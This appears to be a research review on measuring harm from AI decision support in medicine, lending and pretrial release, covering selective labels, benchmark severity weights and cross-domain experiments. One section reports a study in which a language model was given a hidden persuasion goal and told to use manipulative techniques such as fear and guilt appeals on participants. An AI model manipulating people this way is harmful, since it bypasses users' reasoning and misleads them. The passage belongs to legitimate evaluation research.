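Medicine has the most developed severity scales. The clinicians who rated the wrong next steps used a World Health Organization (WHO) classification with five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In the severe class, the patient has symptoms that require life-saving or other major treatment, and has a shortened life expectancy or major lasting damage.

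Medicine also has a legal counterpart to the near-miss. The US Medical Device Reporting regulation requires manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. But US law does not treat all clinical decision software as a medical device, and someone has to suspect the software before filing a report. The reports also omit how often doctors used a device without trouble, so report counts alone cannot be used to compare two products' risks.

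In lending, the bank's own losses are easy to count because they appear in its accounts, but other harms are harder to find. A borrower may keep up payments on an unaffordable loan by going without other things, and the bank records a success. A creditworthy applicant who is refused may borrow elsewhere at a higher price or lose the chance to buy a car for work. Some of these cases appear in complaints, but only when customers know or suspect that something went wrong and object. Discrimination is even harder to spot from a single complaint because detecting it usually requires comparing applicants.

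Pretrial release decisions can cause two kinds of harm, and there is no natural way to weigh one against the other. A court that detains a defendant who would have returned for trial takes away his freedom for nothing, and he may also lose his job. A court that releases a defendant who then attacks someone has contributed to harming a third person. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) write in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* that more than two-thirds of people in US jails are legally presumed innocent and awaiting trial. Police records are an imperfect measure of the harm done by released defendants, because some offences never lead to an arrest and some of the people police arrest are innocent.

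### Outcomes that nobody can observe

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates that selective labels are a problem in pretrial release as well as in lending. In both domains, the decision affects which outcomes are observed, and nobody can calculate the true rate of AI harm without the missing ones.

Suppose a bank records its officers' decisions on 1,000 applications before they see the AI's advice. On that advice, the officers then refuse 50 applicants they would have approved and approve 20 they would have refused. Eight of those 20 later default. The officers' first decisions on these eight were right, so the bank can record eight harms, a rate of 0.8%. But nobody knows how many of the 50 refused applicants would have repaid. If all 50 would have, the true rate is 5.8%.

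The recorded rate of harm therefore makes a more cautious AI look safer. If an AI recommended refusing every applicant and the officers always obeyed, the bank would record no AI harm, however many creditworthy people it turned away.

Bail records are more misleading than lending records because a detained defendant, unlike a refused applicant, has a recorded outcome. That record almost always shows that he appeared in court, because he was in custody. Steging and Zbiegień studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania and found that only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because of extreme events such as escape or death. Ignoring the effect of custody would make almost every detention look unnecessary.

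Steging and Zbiegień trained models to predict failure to appear, using five ways of handling defendants whose detention hid the outcome. Each rests on an assumption that nobody can check from the data:

- Keep the recorded appearance, which assumes that the defendant would also have appeared if released.
- Record a failure to appear, which assumes that the judge was right to detain him.
- Drop the case, which assumes that detained defendants are a random sample of all defendants.
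- Drop the case but give more weight to released defendants who had been unlikely to get bail. This assumes that everyone had some chance of release and that the data include everything that influenced the judge.
- Estimate the outcome from the most similar released defendants, which assumes that the researchers have a valid way to measure similarity.

How researchers record court appearances could completely change an AI-harm rate. Suppose a judge first decides to release 30 defendants, then detains them on the AI's advice. All 30 detentions count as harms if researchers keep the recorded appearances, but none do if they replace those with failures to appear.

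Testing the models on released defendants does not show which method is best. Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method and found the method sometimes changed the predictions more than the type of model did. But on cases with known outcomes, all 15 combinations performed about equally badly. Their average correlation with the outcomes was between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100.

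Even an observed outcome may not show whether the decision was a mistake. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that AI systems for consumer credit and reoffending predict events that have not happened and may never happen. A bank may sensibly approve 100 loans that each have a 5% risk of default, and about five will still default. If an officer had first wanted to refuse one of those five, her change of mind would count as a harm in the AI-harm rate, even though the loan was a reasonable risk when she approved it. A tumour, by contrast, is either present or absent when the radiologist reads the scan.

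In diagnosis, the difficulty is more often that doctors disagree or find out late whether they were right. A patient with an apparently clear scan usually has no biopsy, so a missed cancer may stay hidden until symptoms appear. Researchers often use a panel of experts instead of waiting. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of medical advice for which three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. This agreement is strong, but the specialists mostly reflected the habits of academic medical centres, and a panel can agree and still be wrong about a patient.

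Medicine has some selective labels too. Steging and Zbiegień cite research on predicting survival when doctors may withhold life-sustaining treatment. If a patient dies after doctors withhold treatment, nobody can learn whether the patient would have lived with it.

### Two systems with the same AI-harm rate

Two AI systems can lead people to make the same number of wrong decisions but different kinds of error. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) shows how a change in design can alter the mix. In its experiment, an AI withheld some predictions from clinicians when showing them might do harm. This partly offset the damage that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI was withholding predictions made significantly more false negative errors, meaning they missed more cases. Whether the design helps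 patients on balance depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

Which of two systems does more harm can depend on whose costs are counted. In an invented lending example, systems X and Y each cause errors in 40 of 1,000 decisions, an AI-harm rate of 4%. X mostly leads officers to refuse good applicants, while Y mostly leads them to approve bad loans. Each bad loan costs the bank $5,000, and each wrongful refusal costs it $500 in lost profit. But a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $6,000, because he cannot buy the car he needs for work.

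| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused | 30 | 10 |
| Bad loans approved | 10 | 30 |
| AI-harm rate | 4% | 4% |
| Cost to the bank | $65,000 | $155,000 |
| Cost to the bank and refused applicants | $245,000 | $215,000 |
| The same, plus $2,000 lost by each borrower who defaults | $265,000 | $275,000 |

The choice between X and Y depends on whose losses count. The bank would choose X. A regulator that also counted the losses of refused applicants would choose Y, but adding the losses of borrowers who default would make X the better choice again. In practice, selective labels would make the calculation harder, because the bank would not know that it had lost 30 good customers by using X.

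### Whether harms can share a unit

A common unit of harm would let a regulator compare a missed cancer with a bad loan or a month in jail. The best argument for one is that people who allocate limited resources have to make such comparisons anyway. An agency with ten inspectors must decide how many to send to hospitals and how many to banks. If it simply counts spoiled decisions, it is still weighing harms, because it treats every spoiled decision as equally bad.

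Money could serve as a common measure of harm, but adding up losses in money would hide how differently the same loss affects different people. Money suits loan losses, and governments already put monetary values on small reductions in the risk of death when they assess safety rules. However, a $5,000 loss barely affects a bank and could cause a family to lose its home.

Expected loss is a more specific version of the monetary approach. A lender multiplies the probability of default by the amount owed and by the share it would fail to recover. A $10,000 loan with a 5% risk of default and a 60% loss after default has an expected loss of $300. Evaluators who use this figure judge the decision by the risk at the time, so an officer does not look careless just because one reasonable loan went bad. Expected loss could in principle work for release decisions too, but somebody has to estimate the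 probability, usually from past cases with selective labels. If the estimate comes from the AI under evaluation, its errors will also distort the measure of harm. The lender's formula also omits harm to applicants who are refused.

Healthy life years suit medicine better than criminal justice. Health economists count a year in full health as one and a year with illness as less than one, which lets them compare an early death with a long disability. The unit measures loss of liberty badly, because a person who stays healthy through a year in jail loses nothing on this scale. Researchers could add a penalty for detention, but they would have to set its size by moral judgement rather than from medical data.

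The same type of error can harm one person more than another, so a measure that gives each type a fixed weight cannot capture this difference. *One Size Fits None* (2026) notes that professional standards require an investment adviser to consider a client's capacity to bear risk as well as willingness to take it. The same recommendation may therefore suit one client and endanger another who says he wants the same level of risk.

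Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this idea on health and financial advice, using the same seven-point safety scale for both, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. A language model scored each reply from three AI systems twice, once without information about the user and once with a profile of the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the typical score from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") in both fields. For moderately vulnerable users, it lowered health scores by about a point but left financial scores roughly unchanged.

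The result suggests that the same rating scale can be used in two fields, but it does not establish that a 3 in health represents as much harm as a 3 in finance. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check the model's scores against human ratings, and they advise caution about the exact numbers.

A common unit of harm is easiest to defend when it is used to compare systems within one field and the people affected broadly accept the weights. To compare fields, a regulator would do better to publish the number of errors by type and severity, then check whether its ranking holds across a wide range of conversion rates. If hospitals rank worse than banks only when a month in jail is valued below a certain sum, the unit is poorly chosen, because the value of a month in jail has nothing to do with hospitals or banks.

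### How benchmarks grade severity

Benchmarks for language models already include severity scales, but the scales for medical and financial advice differ widely. They differ even on whether failing to act is a harm. Wu and colleagues count omissions as harm and find that they make up more than 80% of severe errors. In their tests, an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for individual AI systems. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scores omissions separately on a scale from 0 to 4.

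A financial benchmark treats inaction differently. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested AI agents on 828 economic cases, including credit decisions and financial advice. They measured the share of executed actions that broke a rule, and left out cases where the agent took no action. The eight models tested had violation rates between 8.5% and 40.6%. The measure suits a trading limit, which an agent cannot breach by doing nothing. In lending, it could miss the harm when an agent leaves a good applicant without an answer.

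Ling and colleagues also give every violation the same weight, so breaking a rule by a little counts as much as causing a large loss. Other benchmarks weight errors by severity, but on different scales. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe medical errors at 1, 8 and 24. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) weights low, medium and high severity at one-third, two-thirds and one. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which also covers finance, deducts 5, 7 or 10 points for minor, moderate or severe dangerous behaviour that its other categories do not cover. The worst error therefore counts 24 times as much as the mildest in the medical benchmark, compared with three times and twice as much in the two financial ones.

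These differences can change which system looks safer. Suppose systems V and W each worsen 40 decisions, but with different severities, as shown below. A lower weighted total is better.

| | System V | System W |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 26 | 20 |
| Moderate errors | 8 | 18 |
| Severe errors | 6 | 2 |
| Total with the weights of Wu and colleagues (1, 8, 24) | 234 | 212 |
| Total with the weights of *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (⅓, ⅔, 1) | 20.0 | 20.7 |
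| Total with the deductions of *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (5, 7, 10) | 246 | 246 |

W is safer on the medical weights, V is slightly safer on one set of financial weights, and the two tie on the other. The designers meant these weights for different kinds of behaviour, so the differing results don't by themselves make any set wrong. But someone who borrowed a scale from another field could reverse the ranking without noticing.

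Wu and colleagues chose the medical weights to keep the ranking of models stable, not to estimate how much worse severe harm is. They tried many combinations and took the lowest weights at which small changes barely affected the ranking. That is a sensible way to build a leaderboard, but it gives no reason to think that patients would accept 24 mild harms to avoid one severe harm.

The benchmarks also differ in what they count as harm. Wu and colleagues told their experts to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial harm. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) has several language models rate medical replies on seven dimensions, including economic harm. An expensive and useless test could therefore count as harmful under the second benchmark but not the first.

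*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, uses a more general scale: 0 for harmless content, 1–3 for minor and reversible harm, 4–6 for irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7–10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. The scale could in principle cover all three fields, but it would separate some harms poorly. A fatal missed diagnosis would score at least 7, while most wrongful refusals of credit would probably score between 1 and 3, whether they caused a brief inconvenience or a year of hardship. Detention is hard to score because it is unclear whether it counts as reversible when a defendant can be released but cannot recover the lost time.

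### From the AI's reply to the decision

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt at a shared measure. It converts 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics with a common format, of which 460 describe helpful behaviour and 349 describe harmful behaviour. A language model plays a teenager or adult who seeks help over up to six turns, often trying to make the AI fail. Another language model then judges whether the behaviour occurred, and the AI passes if it showed the helpful behaviour or avoided the harmful one.

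Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1% of the time. They avoided harmful behaviour in 34.9% of the relevant conversations about physical health and in 65.0% of those about careers and finance.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that the common format keeps pass rates comparable across domains. The percentages can be compared, but they do not show that AI advice does more harm in health than in finance, because each failure counts once, whatever damage it might do. Failures in health include recommending medication without a clinician's oversight, while failures in finance include leaving out important caveats. The conversations are also stress tests, so the rates do not estimate how often people encounter such behaviour in ordinary use.

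Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared the ranking of the ten models on each benchmark with their ranking on all the others. For helpful behaviour, the median correlation was 0.73, so most benchmarks produced similar rankings. For the financial benchmark it was −0.57, so models that scored better elsewhere tended to do worse on finance. The evidence is weak because it comes from only nine metrics and 54 conversations per model. The two models that tied at 34 passes on finance were only five passes ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra, the best model overall. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a model for financial advice from a general safety ranking.

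The evidence that ImpactBench's tests measure what they should is also mixed. Outside experts made 33 assessments of whether sample conversations adequately tested the intended metrics. They said yes in 20, were unsure in ten and said no in three. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behaviour that may stand in for human impact, not the impact itself.

Harm in decision support also depends on how people respond to the AI's advice, because a recommendation can help or hurt a patient only if the doctor acts on it. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans on average, but they often left out appropriate recommendations from the AI. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's own advice. Scoring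 only the AI's replies would not have revealed this loss. The study did not measure harm to patients, because the physicians wrote plans for reconstructed cases and nobody received the treatment.

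## Experiments that ran one design in several domains

Researchers can test whether a pattern of reliance carries over between two domains by running the same experiment in both. Separate studies are hard to compare because their participants, interfaces and scoring usually all differ. A shared design removes many of these differences, but a bail hearing and a loan application still need different case files and usually different AI models.

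### Ranking displays in pretrial release and lending

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 40 real people. After quality checks, the pretrial setting had 1,156 participants, who estimated the chance that a defendant would be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court. The lending setting had 732, who estimated the chance that a borrower would default.

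Green and Chen built a risk model for each setting and randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions:

- *Baseline*: participants saw only the profile.
- *Prediction*: they also saw the model's estimate.
- *Default*: the answer form already contained the model's estimate, which they could change.
- *Update*: they answered alone, saw the model's estimate and answered again, as in the two-stage protocol.
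- *Explanation*: they saw the estimate and the facts that had pushed it up or down.
- *Feedback*: they saw the estimate and, after answering, learned what had really happened.

Each answer scored one minus the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome. An estimated 30% chance of default scored 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if he defaulted. Green and Chen converted each condition's average score into a "gain", where 0 matches Baseline and 1 matches the model alone.

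| | Pretrial release | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Average score, model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Gain with Feedback | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Gain with Prediction | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Gain with Update | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Across the five conditions that used the model, gains in the two settings had a correlation of 0.96. The rank correlation was 0.9, because the order differed only by a swap of two adjacent conditions. A designer who tested the displays on pretrial cases would also have picked the best one for lending.

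The sizes of the gains carried over less well. Feedback did not help in pretrial release but produced a third of the possible gain in lending. The rank correlation was based on only five conditions and was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Only Feedback and Update differed significantly from Prediction, so the order of the other displays may be due to chance.

The poor result for Feedback is more convincing because it seems to have the same cause in both settings. After participants learned the first outcome, which was always yes or no, many began to give extreme answers. Estimates of 0% became 1.8 times as common in pretrial release and 2.8 times as common in lending.

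Little differed between the settings besides the domain. The participants had similar backgrounds and used the same interface. The lending model was slightly more accurate, and the pretrial profiles included race and gender, which the pretrial model did not use. Green and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released and loans that a lender had granted, so they knew the outcome of every case. But the close match makes this an easy test of whether results carry over. In both tasks, participants estimated a risk from a few facts, and they were not judges or loan officers with professional habits.

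### Two measures that behaved differently

Green and Chen also tested whether participants relied more on the model in cases where it scored higher. They measured reliance by the model's influence, which was how far an answer moved from the typical Baseline answer towards the model's estimate. Influence was 0 if the participant ignored the model and 1 if they adopted its estimate.

Explanation in lending was the only one of the ten combinations of display and setting in which participants relied more on the model where it scored better. In pretrial release, participants who saw explanations relied less on the model where it scored better. A researcher who had tested explanations only in lending could have concluded that they help people judge when to follow an AI.

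The measure may explain part of this contrast. A model's score on a single case depends partly on luck, and estimates near 0% or 100% score better on average than those in the middle. A well-calibrated estimate of 10% scores 0.91 on average, while one of 50% scores 0.75. Participants who readily accepted low estimates would therefore appear to rely on the model at the right times, even if they could not spot its mistakes. If low estimates were more believable for borrowers than for defendants, the result could reverse between the two settings even if participants' judgement was the same in both.

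The Update condition raises a problem for measures that use a person's first answer. Update participants gave better first answers than Baseline participants, averaging 0.772 against 0.750 in pretrial release and 0.799 against 0.757 in lending, although both groups had seen only the profile of the person they were judging. The Update participants had apparently learned from the model's estimates in earlier cases. Seeing the model's estimate for the current case then raised their averages to 0.782 in pretrial release and 0.813 in lending.

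Comparing just their first and final answers would therefore have captured only about a third of the total improvement over Baseline in pretrial release and a quarter in lending. RAIR, RSR and the AI-harm rate have the same weakness, because they count the first answer as what the person would have decided without the AI.

Green and Chen could not repeat one of their pretrial measures in lending because their loan data did not record race. The measure compared the model's influence on judgements of black and white defendants. When the model's estimate was higher than the typical Baseline answer, it had more influence on judgements of black defendants. In the Prediction condition, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants.

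### When better estimates lead to different decisions

People have to balance risk against other values, such as a defendant's liberty, so better estimates of risk do not always produce better decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score changes how people weigh risk against these values. They recruited another 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers and assigned 1,040 to decisions about pretrial release and 1,100 to decisions about government loans for home improvements. The loans are partly meant to help people on low incomes who cannot borrow affordably from a bank.

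Half of the participants in each setting saw a risk score. Within each half, a quarter of the participants each estimated the risk for 40 people, while the rest each made decisions about 30. Green and Chen kept the two tasks separate because asking the decision-makers to estimate risk would have made them think more about risk. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk the decision-makers perceived.

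| | Pretrial release, without → with score | Government loans, without → with score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of risk | 40.6% → 38.9% | 38.5% → 24.3% |
| Quality of estimates (0 to 1) | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| People detained or refused a loan | 44.5% → 42.1% | 22.1% → 23.1% |
| Decisions that were right if judged as predictions | 56.7% → 58.4% | 72.2% → 70.5% |

The score improved estimates in both pretrial release and lending, and by more in lending. But it made pretrial release decisions slightly more accurate and loan decisions slightly less accurate. An evaluator who measured only the estimates would have expected loan decisions to improve most.

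According to Green and Chen, the score affected participants' responses to risk differently in the two settings. In pretrial release, participants became more sensitive to differences in risk. They became 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In lending, participants became more cautious at every level of risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

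Green and Chen estimated through simulations that loan refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only the perceived risk. Refusals instead rose to 23.2% because the score also made people more cautious. In pretrial release, the change in how people responded to risk reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for black defendants, which widened the gap between them by 1.9 points.

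Green and Chen say they do not know why the effects differed. They suggest that people may already think about risk when they make pretrial decisions but not when they award government loans. The score would then have strengthened an existing concern in pretrial decisions and introduced a new one in loan decisions.

The difference may also come partly from how perceived risk was inferred. In lending, the score lowered the average estimate by 14 points, compared with less than two in pretrial release. Participants who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, while those who made decisions could not and may have paid less attention to the score. If the decision-makers still thought the applicants were risky, they would have kept refusing them, and the analysis would have counted this as extra caution. They did not ignore the score entirely, because changes in their decisions about individual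 applicants weakly tracked changes in the estimates. But some of the apparent caution could come from not registering that the applicants were less risky than they had thought.

### Professionals in hiring and banking

Lay participants may behave differently from people who make such decisions for a living. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 706 professionals in human resources and 705 in banking, in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

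The researchers had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes doing sums. Each also received 100 units of an experimental currency from a lender, an investment tripled this to 300, and the applicant chose how much to return. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Those in human resources earned money for each sum that a person they hired had done correctly, while the bankers earned whatever a person they lent to had returned.

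About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from either a "generic" or a "fair" kind of AI. The generic kind used gender and nationality, and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The fair kind used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

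Participants followed the two kinds of AI equally often, so the warning did not make them more sceptical of the generic one. But they relied so little on either that a difference would have been hard to detect. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who decided alone.

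The grades still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not stop the generic AI from causing discrimination.

The nationality result is harder to interpret because it combines participants from two countries. Before making their choices, German participants said they preferred German applicants, and Italian participants said they preferred Italian applicants. The sample included similar numbers from each country, so these opposite preferences would partly cancel out in the average, and the bias within each country could be larger than the overall bias.

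The paper also pools human resources and banking in its main results on reliance and bias, so they don't show whether recruiters and bankers responded alike. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary of the study, the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The pooled results support this conclusion for the two groups combined, but don't show whether it holds for each group.

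Separate results for recruiters and bankers would not fully isolate the effect of the field either. Recruiters judged who could do sums, while bankers judged who would return money, and a participant might hold stereotypes about only one of these qualities. Recruiters also earned more, averaging €6.00 against €4.40 for bankers.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. The interviewees put their company's interests first when these conflicted with fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The experiment had no employer to impose such rules, so the same professionals might follow an AI much more often at work.

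### Whether success in one domain predicts success in another

Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment on manipulation, which means influencing people in ways that bypass or weaken their reasoning. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person took part in one of three domains:

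- In public policy, participants gave their views on a national policy.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one.
- In health, they chose between two invented food supplements.

Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group then read cards with one-sided arguments, while the others discussed the topic with the AI for at least five exchanges. The AI always had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of the participants who talked to it, its instructions also told it to use manipulative techniques. For the other half, the instructions did not mention such techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. Finally, everyone marked their position again and had two chances to act on it.

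Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "strengthened" if a participant started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway to that end of the scale, and as "flipped" if the participant started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. A flipped belief resembles a switch after an initial disagreement, but there is no correct answer, so these measures cannot separate good changes of mind from bad ones.

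The table compares the group whose AI was instructed to manipulate with the group that read cards. The percentages come from the published counts. The figures in brackets are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in the two groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and one above 1 means the outcome was more common with the AI.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
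| Strengthened belief | 56% with AI, 47% with cards (1.46) | 49% with AI, 17% with cards (4.76) | 59% with AI, 58% with cards (1.04) |
| Flipped belief | 49% with AI, 31% with cards (2.10) | 65% with AI, 35% with cards (3.44) | 55% with AI, 46% with cards (1.42) |
| Commitment in principle | 40% with AI, 34% with cards (1.34) | 20% with AI, 17% with cards (1.20) | 21% with AI, 20% with cards (1.07) |
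| Commitment of money | 15% with AI, 12% with cards (1.25) | 62% with AI, 52% with cards (1.52) | 11% with AI, 10% with cards (1.16) |

The AI's effect on belief change was largest in finance and smallest in health. King (2026) wrote in the company's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that "success in one domain does not predict success in another". Akbulut and colleagues make the weaker claim that no domain is "highly predictive" of the others.

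The DeepMind experiment used only one model, so it shows that the model's average effect varied between domains but cannot properly test either claim. If ten models were all less persuasive in health than in finance, but the most persuasive models in finance were also the most persuasive in health, a model's persuasiveness in finance would be a good predictor of its persuasiveness in health, even though the average effects differed. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could make such a comparison in ImpactBench because they had ten models, and Green and Chen could compare five displays.

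Some of that variation may come from the cards. Finance was the domain where participants who talked to the AI were least likely to strengthen their beliefs (49%), but it had the highest odds ratio because its cards had so little effect. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the same 49% would have given an odds ratio of about 0.7, and the AI would have appeared less persuasive than the cards.

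The figure for the finance cards may be low because they presented analysts' opinions, which may have been less convincing than the reviews from supposed users on the health cards. Or people may be slower to change an investment plan than a preference for a supplement, in which case the AI's 49% is impressive. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every group received arguments.

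The actions also differed between domains. To commit money, participants in public policy gave up part of a bonus to support a campaign, and those in health gave up part of one for a trial of their supplement. Those in finance could invest an extra bonus that might double, stay the same or halve. Investing could be a sensible gamble, which helps to explain why about half did so even after reading only the cards. The ranking of the domains depended on the outcome measured. Finance had the highest odds ratio for committing money, but public policy had the highest for commitment in principle, which in that domain meant signing a petition.

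Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it less engaging on health. Participants in that domain rated it less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive. If this explanation is right, the gap between health and finance might change in size with another model, even with the same people and tasks.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. UK and US participants were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of the 12 comparisons in the paper's table, although its text gives nine of 14. But these tests pooled the experimental conditions within each country, so they show that people in India changed their beliefs or took the actions at different rates, but not whether the AI had a different effect there. To find that out, the researchers would have to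 compare the AI with the cards in each country and test whether the gap varied.

### Counting manipulative techniques

Counting how often an AI behaves badly is easier than testing its effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues checked whether the count could replace the test, but only in public policy. The model used at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% without such instructions. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four public policy outcomes.

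Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions around them. This does not prove that appeals to fear backfire, since the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting.

The counts of manipulative techniques also contain errors, because another language model identified the techniques and was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on harder ones. Such errors would make any real link between techniques and outcomes look weaker. The frequency of manipulation may therefore predict its success better than the experiment suggests, but it is not yet a safe substitute for measuring what people do.

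### Trust among lay people and doctors

Trust and reliance often do not change together. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, explanations raised RAIR without changing average trust. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found a closer link between trust and reliance in two different groups. Lay people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions of their symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases under the two-stage protocol, with advice from a simulated AI. After each case, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

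Srinivasan and Thomason report that when a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, trust at the start of the case was strongly correlated with reliance on the AI. In these cases, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

This is consistent with the earlier evidence that trust predicts reliance poorly, because the studies measured trust in different ways. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants how much they trusted one AI immediately before its next piece of advice. They note that previous researchers had found no link between reliance and a person's general propensity to trust, which is a personality trait. The hotel-review experiment compared the average trust of two groups, which can stay the same while individual participants'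 trust rises and falls from case to case.

Feedback may also have strengthened the link between trust ratings and reliance. A participant who has just learned that she followed wrong advice from the AI has reason to lower her rating and reject the next suggestion. A loan officer may wait years for such feedback or never receive it. Her trust might then depend on what colleagues say about the system or how polished it looks, and be less related to whether she follows a particular recommendation. Asking for a rating after every case may also make people act more consistently with their stated trust.

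The two groups differed in expertise as well as field, and the doctors received higher base pay. The AI was right in 71% of cases in the main version of each task. Working alone, the lay people were right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 74%. Base rates like these can change reliance scores even when behaviour is the same.

The number of possible answers also affected the measure of overreliance, which was the share of disagreements with a wrong AI in which the participant switched to its answer. On the science questions, which had two options, this equals one minus RSR. The doctors had four options, so their overreliance score also includes switches from one wrong diagnosis to another, which do not reduce accuracy. The measure of underreliance is unaffected and equals one minus RAIR in both tasks.

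Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an AI could use trust ratings to reduce errors. The AI gave reasons for its advice when users' trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across the two tasks. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. Such a system would need to keep asking users how much they trusted it, because attempts to infer low or high trust from their interactions were not accurate enough.

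### Which patterns recurred

The ranking of designs carried over between domains better than the size of their effects. This was true of Green and Chen's displays, and there is weak evidence of it in the DeepMind experiment. That experiment measured four outcomes in three domains, and the odds ratio was higher when the AI had instructions to manipulate in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, and outcomes from the same participants are not independent. Still, a company testing in any of the three domains would have reached the same conclusion about which set of instructions was more dangerous, though not about how dangerous they were.

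People also had poor insight into their own decisions in both settings. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, more confident participants were no more accurate in any condition in either setting, and they were less accurate in two of the lending conditions. In both settings of the 2021 experiment, participants who had seen a risk score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although the analysis indicated that they had become more attentive to risk. Asking users whether an AI has influenced them is therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for recording their decisions in either domain.

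Effects on final decisions were less consistent. Risk scores made decisions more accurate in pretrial release but less accurate in lending. The relationship between explanations and calibration also reversed between the two domains. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI that was not instructed to manipulate was much better than cards at strengthening beliefs in finance, but worse in health.

A shared label can also make experiments look more comparable than they are. In Green and Chen's 2019 study, "lending" meant predicting defaults on commercial loans. In their 2021 study, it meant awarding government loans with a social purpose, and in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, it meant guessing who would return money in a game. These tasks differ in what counts as a good decision, so a result from one may not hold for the others.

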